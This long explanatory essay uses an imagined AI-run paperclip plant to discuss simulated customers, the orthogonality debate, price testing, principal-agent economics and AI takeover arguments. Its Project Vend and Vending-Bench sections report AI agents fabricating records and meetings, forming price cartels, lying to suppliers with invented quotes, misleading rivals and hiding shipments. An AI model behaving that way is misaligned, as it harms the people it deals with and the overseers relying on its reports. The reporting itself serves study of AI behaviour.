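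Other studies have found more specific quirks. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) asked a model to choose between brands of nappies and found that demand for Pampers mostly fell as the price rose, but increased slightly at prices of 35 and 40. The paper suggests that demand was high overall partly because the prompt placed the simulated customer in a shop to buy nappies. *MALLES* (2026), which trained models on real sales records, had to shuffle the list of products because the models favoured whichever came first. Some errors shrink as models improve. Brand and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-3.5 valued a projector built into a laptop about three times as highly as people did, while GPT-4o came close to the human figure, according to a summary in Tigre and Souto's *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026).

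Predicting individuals is harder than predicting averages. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it answer new questions as that person would. Over 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between the answers of these "digital twins" and those of the real people averaged only 0.20. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only each person's demographic details scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

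The twins' average answers were more useful, but on a typical question they were about as far from the truth as the average of a sample of ten people. Their answers also varied less than people's did in 154 of the 164 cases, which matters to a seller because the few customers who care most about a product are often the ones who buy it. The twins were also too rational. In one study, they did not show the attraction effect, in which people like an option more when a slightly worse version of it appears beside it. Shops rely on this effect when they design price lists. Most of these tests used GPT-4.1, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results overall.

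Tigre and Souto distinguish between a simulated panel that contains the wrong mix of customers and one whose customers give the wrong answers. Suppose half of the clip plant's potential customers are offices, of which 20% would buy, and half are schools, of which 40% would, so the true figure is 30%. A panel with 80% offices and 20% schools gives 24% even if every simulated customer answers correctly. The AI can correct this by giving each school more weight. But if the model also predicts that 40% of offices would buy, the corrected figure is 40%, and no weighting of the two groups will bring it down to 30%. To find this error, the AI has to ask some real offices.

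Even then, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Tigre and Souto found that their correction worked well when the reasons for not answering, such as age, were visible in the data, but failed badly when people's willingness to answer depended on what they would have said. They also tested digital twins on pricing questions and found no failure for the whole sample, but the twins were not reliable enough for particular groups of customers.

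It is also unclear how much a better simulation improves decisions. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) used simulated answers to a survey about small treats to choose among seven prices, from 10 to 600 yuan, and checked the results against 97 real people. The prices chosen by its new method did not reliably earn more than those chosen by a simpler one, as the uncertainty range for the difference included zero. For the clip plant, a simulated panel would probably be most useful for choosing which new clip to try first. The plant would still need some real sales to set the price.

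### Would an AI that understood people give up its goal?

An AI that could predict people this well would know that nobody wants another million paperclips, so one might expect it to notice that its goal is absurd.

Müller and Cannon (2021) make an argument of this kind in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The usual argument that AI could destroy humanity has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think they use "intelligence" in different senses. To escape human control, an AI needs general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. The second premise is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is just the ability to reach a given goal.

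They imagine a program that plays the board game Go and realises that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. To think of this, it has to look beyond the board. They argue that it should then also be able to realise that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Any line between the thoughts it can have and the thoughts it can't seems arbitrary to them. Similarly, the clip plant's AI has to know that night lorries keep the neighbours awake, because the neighbours might get the plant closed. By the same argument, it might also conclude that the neighbours' sleep matters more than the clips.

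Häggström answers that the AI can consider this thought without accepting it as true. If "matters more" means "leads to more clips", the thought is false, and a more intelligent AI is less likely to believe it. The same applies when the AI asks whether to replace its goal with another, such as preserving ecosystems. It has to judge the new goal by the only standard it has, the number of clips. Switching would usually mean fewer clips, so the AI keeps its original goal.

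He describes one case in which the clip maker would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every clip it finds unless the clip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ clips, the size of a Swedish mountain. The clip maker accepts because its plant would need about 270 million years to make that many. But it changes its goal for the sake of the clips, and its understanding of why people value forests plays no part in the decision.

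The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximizing clips. Its real goal would have been to make clips until it found something worthier to do. He later admitted that this is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal of that kind, which is the point in dispute. He would be wrong if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. He doubts that all three hold but doesn't rule it out.

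Müller and Cannon consider an AI that knows what is right but has no motive to do it. They treat this as an extra assumption that its supporters would have to defend, and point out that philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is possible. The assumption is much easier to defend for ordinary preferences than for moral truths, since a fraudster can understand exactly what his victims want without wanting them to have it.

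Suppose a night shift would make 300,000 extra clips, but each night of noise brings a 2% chance that the neighbours get the plant closed for 30 days, which would lose 30 million clips. The expected loss is 600,000 clips, so the AI doesn't run the shift. If the neighbours are poor and badly organised and the chance is only 0.5%, the expected loss is 150,000 clips and the AI runs it. The AI knows equally well in both cases how much the noise bothers them, but its decision depends on their power to stop it. It would value their sleep for its own sake only if its goal included that, and Müller and Cannon do not show that greater intelligence would add it to the goal.

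Real AIs won't necessarily be like this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for arguing only that great intelligence could go with almost any goal, then proceeding as if they had shown that hostile goals were likely. Developers train today's language models both to understand what people want and to help them get it, so the two occur together more often than the thought experiment suggests. But this depends on how well the training works.

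People who worry about AI risk often argue that the obvious remedy, telling the AI to make clips "in the way we mean", relies on an understanding the AI gains only after its goal is set. Suppose the owners build the AI in January with the goal of making as many clips as possible. By December it understands that they wanted a profitable business. It can use this knowledge to predict when they will lose patience, but it has no reason to adopt their goal. A good understanding of people makes the AI safer only if the owners built it in January to aim at what they meant, when neither they nor the AI could say precisely what that was. Otherwise, it makes the AI better at getting round them.

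### Could a producer be built to know little about people?

That second possibility has led some researchers to suggest building AIs that don't model people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that an AI's knowledge of people makes its work harder to check. They imagine asking an AI to design a city's transport system. If the AI knows nothing about people and its design looks good to human experts, the design probably is good. If it knows what experts like, it may have found a design that only looks good to them.

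Suppose half of the plans that the clip plant's AI proposes are good, and the owners approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved plan then has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI knows how to make bad plans persuasive, so that the owners approve 80% of them, that chance falls to 53%, even though the owners are just as careful as before. This is barely above the 50% chance that a plan is good before the owners review it.

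Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a small programming mistake could do more harm in an AI that models people well, because such an AI is close to one that manipulates them. They add that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer. However, they admit that an AI without human models would be harder to use. Its designers would have to translate every task into terms that don't mention people, and any explicit description of a task tends to leave out something people care about. Even a task that seems unrelated to people carries some information about whoever set it.

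A milder version would allow a few simple models of people. In *Behaviorist genie*, a page from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, Yudkowsky proposes an AI that cannot model minds in more detail than an approved list permits. It could still become extremely good at handling materials and technology. One way to build it is to have the AI detect when a problem starts to involve minds and switch to an approved model. Another is to use only known algorithms that don't improve themselves, and limit their abilities by hand.

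Either way, the designers need to recognise every attempt to model a person or anything that people affect. That covers nearly everything in a business, since people affect the price of wire, delivery times and the electricity bill. If human supervisors had to approve each new topic and the AI proposed one a second, they would face 86,400 decisions a day. Yudkowsky accepts that the restriction is severe and would rule out many obvious ways of teaching an AI what people value. A commenter on the page doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, and thinks that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people must already have something deeply wrong with it.

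*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a stricter design called STEM AI. Its developers would train it only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that its reasoning stays within those subjects. It might cure diseases or invent new materials, which could be worth more than anything else an AI could do. It could design a faster bending machine for the clip plant, but it could not negotiate the machine's price.

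Hubinger doesn't think a STEM AI's goals would be safe just because it was ignorant of people. A powerful enough STEM AI would probably still seek resources and try to preserve itself, which could bring it into conflict with humans, and it might build other AIs that do think about people. It also couldn't help researchers make later AIs safe, because that work requires thinking about people. The world might then get much more powerful technology without getting better at controlling it.

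Another difficulty for all three proposals is that knowledge of people can be implicit. If Richens and colleagues are right, an AI that reliably makes good bets about whether customers will pay on time must carry information about how often they do, even if nobody gave it a model of a customer. Even an AI trained without human data would soon gain such knowledge if it learned from its own sales. A language model starts with far more, because it has learned from text that people wrote.

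But not all knowledge of people is equally useful for deceiving them. An elasticity of 3 describes a crowd and is little help in tricking any one buyer, whereas a good negotiator's model of the purchasing manager could be used to deceive that manager. A cautious designer might therefore let the plant's AI use averages over thousands of customers and forbid it to make predictions about individuals. The AI could still set its price, order its wire and forecast its cash, but it would probably lose the school contract and would have no good way to spot the firm that orders 10 million clips and disappears.

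## Learning what the agent does not know

An AI that takes over the clip plant without knowing its customers or suppliers may remember something useful from its training. It can also look things up, ask people, or try something and see what happens.

A language model starts with a lot of the first kind of knowledge, such as that banks lend against unpaid invoices, that steel rusts and that suspiciously cheap goods are often bad. Its training data doesn't include how many clips the local offices buy in August, because nobody wrote that down. Much of the data, including the price of wire, is also out of date.

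The AI can fill some of these gaps by looking things up. It can find today's wire price, the minimum wage or a mill's terms of delivery in a few minutes. It can also ask people, who may know things that no website records but may have reasons to mislead it. For example, a mill's salesman who wants an order will probably say that deliveries are always on time, even if some are late.

The AI can learn some facts only by acting, because nobody knows them yet. Examples are how the plant's customers would respond to a price they have never been charged, and whether a new supplier's wire will crack in these particular machines. An LLM agent has an extra difficulty because its training normally ends before it starts the job, so whatever it learns on the job has to fit into its context window (the text it can take into account at one time) or into notes that it writes and later rereads.

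### How long a price test takes

Suppose the plant sells its million clips a day in 100 orders of 10,000, and the AI is testing whether a slightly higher price would lose 5% of those orders. If customers order independently and at a steady average rate, the number of orders each day follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. The standard deviation is then 10 orders a day, twice the 5-order drop the AI is trying to detect, so the AI can learn almost nothing from one day at each price.

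A common standard for such tests is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. These two requirements supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula

days at each price = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × average daily orders ÷ (change in daily orders)²

For a change of 5 orders in 100, this gives 7.84 × 200 ÷ 25, or about 63 days at each price and 126 days for the whole test.

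Because the formula divides by the square of the change, detecting a 10% change takes 16 days at each price, while detecting a 1% change takes more than four years. Real orders also vary more than the Poisson distribution implies, since schools buy in September and offices close at Christmas. If the standard deviation is 20 orders instead of 10, every test takes four times as long. The AI can alternate the two prices from day to day so that it doesn't mistake a seasonal change in orders for the effect of a price, but regular customers may then wait for the cheaper days.

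The AI doesn't need most of this precision. With an elasticity of 3, a price rise of 1.7% is enough to lose 5% of orders, and a price 1.7% above the best one costs the plant less than a dollar a day in profit, which is too little to justify four months of testing. But a price of $0.004 would lose more than half of the orders, and the AI would notice after a single day.

Suppliers are harder to test than prices, because the plant deals with them less often. To tell whether a mill delivers late 10% or 20% of the time, the AI needs about 86 deliveries by the same standards, which takes more than two years at one delivery every ten days. It would do better to ask the mill's other customers. Waiting to learn about fires or fraud from experience is even worse, because the first case may close the plant.

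### Trying new prices and using the best one

The AI can only test a price by charging it, so it loses profit while it tests a bad one. Suppose it is choosing between two prices and can't tell which earns more. It tries each for a set number of days, then charges whichever did better for the rest of the year. Each order earns about $10, so chance alone moves daily profit by about $100. The table gives the AI's expected regret, the profit it can expect to lose compared with charging the better price all year.

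| True difference in daily profit | 7 days at each price | 21 days at each price | 63 days at each price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $850 | $810 | $780 |
| $50 | $3,420 | $1,900 | $3,180 |
| $150 | $1,180 | $3,150 | $9,450 |

If the prices differ by $50 a day, a one-week test of each is too short, and the AI picks the wrong one 17% of the time. If they differ by $150, a nine-week test of each wastes thousands of dollars, because one week would almost certainly have been enough. The AI can't choose the right test length without knowing the difference it is trying to measure.

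Better rules decide as they go along. A well-known one gives each price a score, made up of its average profit so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the AI has tried it, and the AI always charges the price with the highest score. A price that looks poor after two days therefore gets another chance, but one that looks poor after fifty days rarely does. For K prices over T days, where T is large, rules of this kind guarantee that

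expected regret ≤ C × σ × √(K × T × log T)

where σ is the chance variation in daily profit and C is a constant. No rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(KT). Over four times as many days, the limit on total regret roughly doubles, so the limit on the average daily loss roughly halves. Trying nine times as many prices roughly triples it. The constants in the standard proofs are so large that the bound promises nothing useful about the plant's first year, though in practice these rules usually do much better than the bound.

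The guarantee also assumes that the best price never changes and that the AI can afford every trial. If demand drifts, the AI has to keep retesting prices it had rejected. If the plant has only $20,000 and the AI pays all of it in advance to test a new mill, one bad result would leave no money for another trial, so it should order one tonne for $1,000 first.

### A simulated shop with hidden rules

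*EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out the rules of a business for themselves. In one of its three simulated businesses, the agent runs a vending operation for a year, with more than 600 possible products. It can take up to four actions a day, such as researching products, ordering stock and changing prices, and it gets a daily financial report. Its sales depend largely on how demand for each product changes with the season and how strongly customers react to price, but it never sees either.

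The agent can see only its latest 128 steps. At four actions a day, that is about a month, so it would struggle to detect a yearly seasonal pattern or finish the 63-day test above without keeping notes.

Gemini 3 Pro ended with an average net worth of 11,272, Gemini 3 Flash with 5,676, DeepSeek V3.2 with 2,125, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1,844 and GPT-5.2 with 1,062. Hu and colleagues found that Pro kept using its daily actions to explore the market, while Flash often waited. Pro researched products and set prices intensively at first, then settled into a routine of reordering, which is roughly the right strategy under the theory of regret.

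Extra memory helped both models in this business. Hu and colleagues tried four kinds. The best kind for Flash raised its result to 10,099, and a different kind was best for Pro, raising its result to 18,939. Showing the models a longer history was less reliable. It gives the model more evidence, but the model still has to find the relevant part. In another of the three businesses, Pro did best with 128 steps of history and got steadily worse as Hu and colleagues extended it to 1,024.

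That other business is an online content platform, where the agent tries to attract as many daily users as possible. The number of users depends on the quantity and quality of posts, through a formula the agent never sees. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won with an average of 1,595 users. It had 643 posts of middling quality, while the runner-up had 326 better ones. Quantity mattered more under the formula. Three human experts, who had 15 minutes to get used to the controls, averaged 1,404.

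These results show that a model can find a good strategy without being told the rules, but not how much it learned about the rules. Hu and colleagues scored the vending agents by net worth, so an agent that searched the catalogue diligently could do well even with a poor idea of how customers react to price. Newer models have replaced most of the ones they tested. The simulated customers also follow fixed formulas and never ask for a discount.

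### Claude runs a shop in Anthropic's office

Real customers do ask for discounts, as Anthropic found in 2025 when its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, was told to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, send emails, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers on Slack. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

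Claudius was good at finding things. It quickly found two suppliers when somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it set up a pre-order service for unusual items when somebody else suggested one.

Claudius was much worse at making money. After an employee half-jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, other employees started asking for metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, so it sold them at a loss. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of them. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

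Customers persuaded Claudius to issue discount codes, reduce prices it had quoted, and give some items away, including a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that nearly all of its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed and said it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. At the clip plant, a 25% discount for all customers would cut daily profit from $1,000 to $250 if it brought in no extra sales.

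Claudius's records were not always true, either, and an agent that learns from its own notes can learn their errors. For a while Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. For a day or so it insisted that it was a person who could put on a blue blazer and deliver goods. Its notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

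### New models, new tools and an AI chief executive

Anthropic changed several things at once for the second phase, according to its report on that phase, *Project Vend* (2025). It replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a stock list showing what Claudius had paid for each item, a web browser for comparing suppliers' prices, and payment links for collecting money before placing an order.

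Anthropic also required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic counts this requirement among its most effective changes.

The new chief executive, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, was less successful. It set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week, and had to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which give up the whole sale. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic wrote firmer instructions. Anthropic concluded that the business may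 have started making money in spite of its chief executive. The two agents ran on the same model, so they had many of the same weaknesses.

Another new agent, Clothius, worked out better. It designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other goods, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Many of these goods sold at a decent profit. Even some tungsten cubes became profitable, and making a profit on them got much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them itself.

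By the end of the phase, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and Claudius also had machines in New York and London. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up. Anthropic says it also helped that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

The employees had moved on to other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until somebody told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. When another employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, and ended up announcing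 that a member of staff had been elected to run the business.

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agents there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Outside the company, the new tools and the chief executive were not enough to protect the shop from customers determined to get things for free.

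### A simulated year with dishonest suppliers

Real shops produce data slowly. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports just over $14,000 in total sales from seven AI-run vending machines in offices. At $3 an item, that would be only about 4,700 purchases. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how the company has since put an AI in charge of a whole shop in San Francisco. To compare many models, Andon Labs uses a simulation, much as the AutoVend test did with its 20 machines.

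In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. It pays $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. It finds suppliers by searching the internet and orders from them by email. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

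Andon Labs added several difficulties it had met with its real machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or offer one thing and deliver another. Even honest suppliers charge as much as they can get. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers write in to demand refunds. These difficulties test some of the knowledge that formulas for ordering stock leave out. GPT-5.1 was among the first models to run into trouble. Futurism reports that it paid one supplier before settling what it was ordering, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 and energy drinks for $6.

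Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best model as of late September 2026 made about a quarter of that. The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard with the newer scores in its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Fraction of $63,000 |
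|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

Each figure is an average of only five or six runs, so the smaller gaps mean little. The balances also leave out the cost of running the model. A year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees and a year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104, so Astra's $1,087 lead over Sol shrinks to $381 after fees. The $63,000 is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn and isn't based on a human score. Still, a gap that large suggests even the best models miss a lot of profit.

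Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at the same rate all year and get good prices from suppliers, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. Because a year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, steady tool use depends on sustaining performance over a long run. Getting good prices depends partly on knowledge, but the agent can get that knowledge by sending more emails.

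新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model than any in the table, recognised that it was in a test. The model recalled the research paper about the test, including that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a basic level of sales. It therefore knew the form of the demand curve before it had sold anything, which no real shopkeeper does, but it came only 12th.

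The model seems to have been too suspicious. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It haggled weakly and placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Some of its suspicions were correct, since suppliers in the test do cheat and go bankrupt. But it still had to buy from somebody, and it could not tell which suppliers to trust from what it remembered of the paper.

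### Price-fixing and invented quotes

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and compete on price. Each agent is scored on its own balance. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that urgently needed stock.

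Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that this later version of Claude formed fewer cartels and deceived less than earlier versions, but also earned less. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found the old behaviour again in another later version. Fable 5 planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so it could control the rival's prices, and it told a supplier about a cheaper quote that didn't exist.

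Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it recognised at one point that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later proposed similar schemes anyway. It also broke 11 truces with rivals and paid just $8.54 in refunds over the six games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol also broke its word, suggesting a minimum price and soon selling below it.

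Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, but it lied to suppliers. In one run it paid $1.35 for a soda, then told another supplier it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. In another, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its last distributor's prices. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

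GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers too. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. However, GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. A model can evidently do better in this test without deception, though deception may bring in some money.

An invented quote works only if the model can predict roughly what the supplier will believe and how far it will cut its price to win the order. So these models do have some understanding of other people's minds, and they use it. The test also makes lying look less risky than it is, because only the bank balance at the end of the year counts. A model loses nothing if a supplier refuses to deal with it the year after. But the clip plant will still need wire next year, and a mill that discovers an invented quote may ask for payment in advance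 afterwards.

### Why the AI shopkeepers failed

Some of the failures happened because the agents lacked information they could not have had at the start. EcoGym hides how customers react to price, and the agents in Vending-Bench 2 can't tell at first which suppliers are honest. These gaps in knowledge must account for part of the shortfall from $63,000, but the tests don't show how much. A much better agent would start with the same gaps but close them faster.

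More often, the agents had the relevant knowledge or could have looked it up quickly. Claudius had a search tool when it priced the metal cubes, and it understood and agreed with the argument against its employee discount. Sonnet 4.5 had probably read about both the ban on onion futures and California's minimum wage during training, but it recalled neither when it mattered. The success of Anthropic's procedure supports this diagnosis, because it made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting without teaching it anything new about business. Similarly, Fable 5.2 knew more about the demand curve than its rivals did but earned less than many of them.

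The discounts, free items and refunds look like a different problem. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful left it making decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The chief executive's behavior fits this explanation, since it was supposed to bring discipline but ran on the same model and replaced many of the discounts with refunds. Poor memory could also explain part of the problem. When Claudius brought back discount codes after giving them up, it may have given in to a customer or lost track of its own decision.

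If training is to blame, the effect is not permanent. A year after Claudius was giving things away, Opus 5 was refusing nearly every refund. The model was newer, but the instructions were also different, since under those of Vending-Bench 2 only the agent's bank balance counts. The run of Claude models suggests that it is difficult to build a shopkeeper that is firm with hagglers and still pays the refunds it owes.

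A clip maker with a production goal would count a clip it gave away the same as one it sold, but agreeing to customers' requests could still ruin it. If it let customers pay a month later, for example, it could run out of cash. It could quickly work out this risk from its own accounts, as long as something made it check before replying.

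## Delegating to people, firms and other AI systems

Delegation means having a person, a firm or another AI system do a task without needing to know how it is done. An AI that fails to check costs before quoting a price could hire someone to check them. A freight company that brings wire to the clip plant handles driving hours, axle weights and low bridges, while the plant's AI deals only with the invoice and the truck's arrival. An accountant can file the plant's taxes even if the AI has no concept of depreciation.

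An AI that delegates a delivery still has to specify what it wants. An order for "a tonne of wire by Monday", for example, omits the requirement that the wire be dry. The AI also has to choose among freight companies that all promise to be punctual, judge whether the driver did the job properly when the truck arrives, and pay in a way that rewards good work. If it pays a bonus for speed but nothing for care, the company may deliver the coils early but dented.

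### Hiring somebody with other interests

Economists call this the principal–agent problem. A principal wants something done and hires an agent to do it, but the agent has aims of its own and usually knows more about the work. (Here the plant's AI is the principal, and the "agent" may be a man with a truck.)

A contract helps, but no contract covers everything, because nobody can list all that might happen and some of what matters, such as whether the driver took care, is hard to prove in court. Economists call such contracts incomplete. Suppose a bridge closes and the truck needs a detour that costs $300. If the contract has no clause about closed bridges, the two sides have to agree on who pays while the wire sits in the truck.

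When the contract gives no answer, the outcome depends on who owns what and who can leave the deal. If the freight company owns the only trucks in the district, the AI will probably pay the $300. If another company could collect the wire tomorrow, it probably won't have to. The AI therefore needs to know who else has trucks, but very little about the trucks themselves.

### How often to check a contractor

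Suppose the AI hires a contractor to buy its wire. On each order the contractor can make $200 by cheating, for instance by taking a payment from a mill to accept poor wire. If the AI finds out, it ends the contract, which is worth $1,000 to the contractor. A contractor who cares only about money will stay honest if

chance that the AI catches the cheating × $1,000 ≥ $200

The checks must therefore catch at least 20% of cheating. The AI can do this without becoming an expert buyer, for example by comparing the invoice with a published price or bending a sample of the wire to see whether it cracks. If a check reveals cheating half the time, the AI has to check 40% of orders. It can also pay the contractor more, since a contractor who stands to lose $2,000 stays honest with half as many checks, but the AI then overpays for the work.

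Here the AI needs to know more about the contractor than about wire. The $1,000 is what the contractor would lose if dismissed, and that loss may be close to nothing if other clients are waiting. A contractor who is about to retire has nothing to lose on the last order. If the plant grows until the contractor can make $2,000 by cheating on one order, no amount of checking will deter cheating, because even certain dismissal costs the contractor only $1,000. The AI then has to split the order between contractors or withhold payment until the wire has been through the machines.

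### Work that cannot be judged by its results

Suppose an engineer tells the AI that a bearing in the cutting machine is worn, and charges for a new one. The machine runs well afterwards, but it would also have run well if the old bearing had been sound, so the AI can never learn from the result whether the old one was worn. Economists call such services credence goods, because the customer has to take the seller's word that the work was needed. Car repairs are a familiar example.

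Say the engineer makes $200 from a needless replacement and values the contract at $1,000, as before. The AI's chance of catching the cheating is now zero, and a larger penalty multiplied by zero is still zero. Dismissing engineers at random doesn't help either. If the AI dismisses honest and dishonest engineers equally often, the engineer expects to lose the same amount either way and may as well take the $200. What keeps the engineer honest is the difference:

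(chance of dismissal if dishonest − chance of dismissal if honest) × $1,000 ≥ $200

The AI has to be at least 20 percentage points more likely to dismiss a dishonest engineer than an honest one, and for that it has to know something about bearings. It could keep the old bearings and learn to recognise wear, or measure how much the machine vibrates before the repair. It needs far less expertise than the engineer, since it never has to fit a bearing and can be wrong fairly often.

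A second engineer could inspect the first one's work, but the AI would have to judge that engineer too, and the two may be friends. The AI could instead pay someone who doesn't sell repairs a fixed fee for the diagnosis. This removes the motive to invent faults, but gives the inspector no reason to look closely.

The AI can more easily deter the engineer from inventing faults by having a new bearing fitted and then asking for a diagnosis. If at least one in five of the sound bearings the engineer sees is a test like this, and the engineer can't tell which, inventing faults brings no gain on balance. All the AI needs to know about bearings for this test is that new ones aren't worn. Testing whether the engineer misses real faults takes more knowledge, because the AI needs a bearing that it knows is bad.

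### Why a clip maker might not build a stronger helper

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) describes controlling a superintelligent AI as a version of the principal–agent problem. He says the usual remedies are too imperfect to rule out a catastrophe when the agent is that powerful. But he thinks the AI would have the same kind of trouble with its own helpers, and that this might stop it from taking over the world.

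Gans models a "jungle" economy, an idea from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, in which anyone can seize the resources of anyone weaker. The paperclip-making AI starts with no power but can use resources to gain some. If each increase in power brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps gaining power until it holds all the resources. This is the familiar paperclip disaster, and Gans accepts that it follows if the AI can gain power by itself.

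Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with targeted goals, because specialists learn faster, and that gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. The clip maker therefore has to decide whether to switch one on. He says that a control problem exists if the new AI has different interests from the party that switches it on, wants more resources than that party and all weaker ones hold, and ends up stronger than that party. These conditions hold when a person switches on a clip maker and also when a clip maker switches on a power-seeker. The power-seeker would put everything it could seize, including the clip maker's wire, into gaining more power. The clip maker would go from making some clips to making none, so it leaves the power-seeker off.

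Research helpers are safe in this model. An AI that only looks for ways to turn wood into material for paperclips can't seize resources, so the paperclip maker can always cut off its supply. The research AI also won't switch on a power-seeking AI, because it would lose its own resources.

If Gans is right, the clip maker would get everything it uses through voluntary trade. However clever it became, it would still have to offer mills and landowners something they wanted, or have someone else make the offer.

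### Helpers that want the same thing

Gans considers whether the clip maker could instead give the power-seeker the goal of getting resources and handing them over. He argues that the power-seeker could never be certain it had enough power to finish the job, and that switching itself off would be irreversible. It would therefore keep gathering power, using resources that the clip maker would rather turn into clips.

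Gans's argument works against a helper that aims to serve the clip maker, but the clip maker can instead build one that aims to make as many paperclips as possible. If that helper takes over the plant and runs it better, the first AI loses its power, but its goal is still met because it doesn't matter who makes the clips. People can't easily do the same, because nobody can write down everything that people value. The argument therefore seems weakest for the kind of AI Gans applies it to, one whose goal is simple to state, though making sure that a new AI has even a simple goal may be hard.

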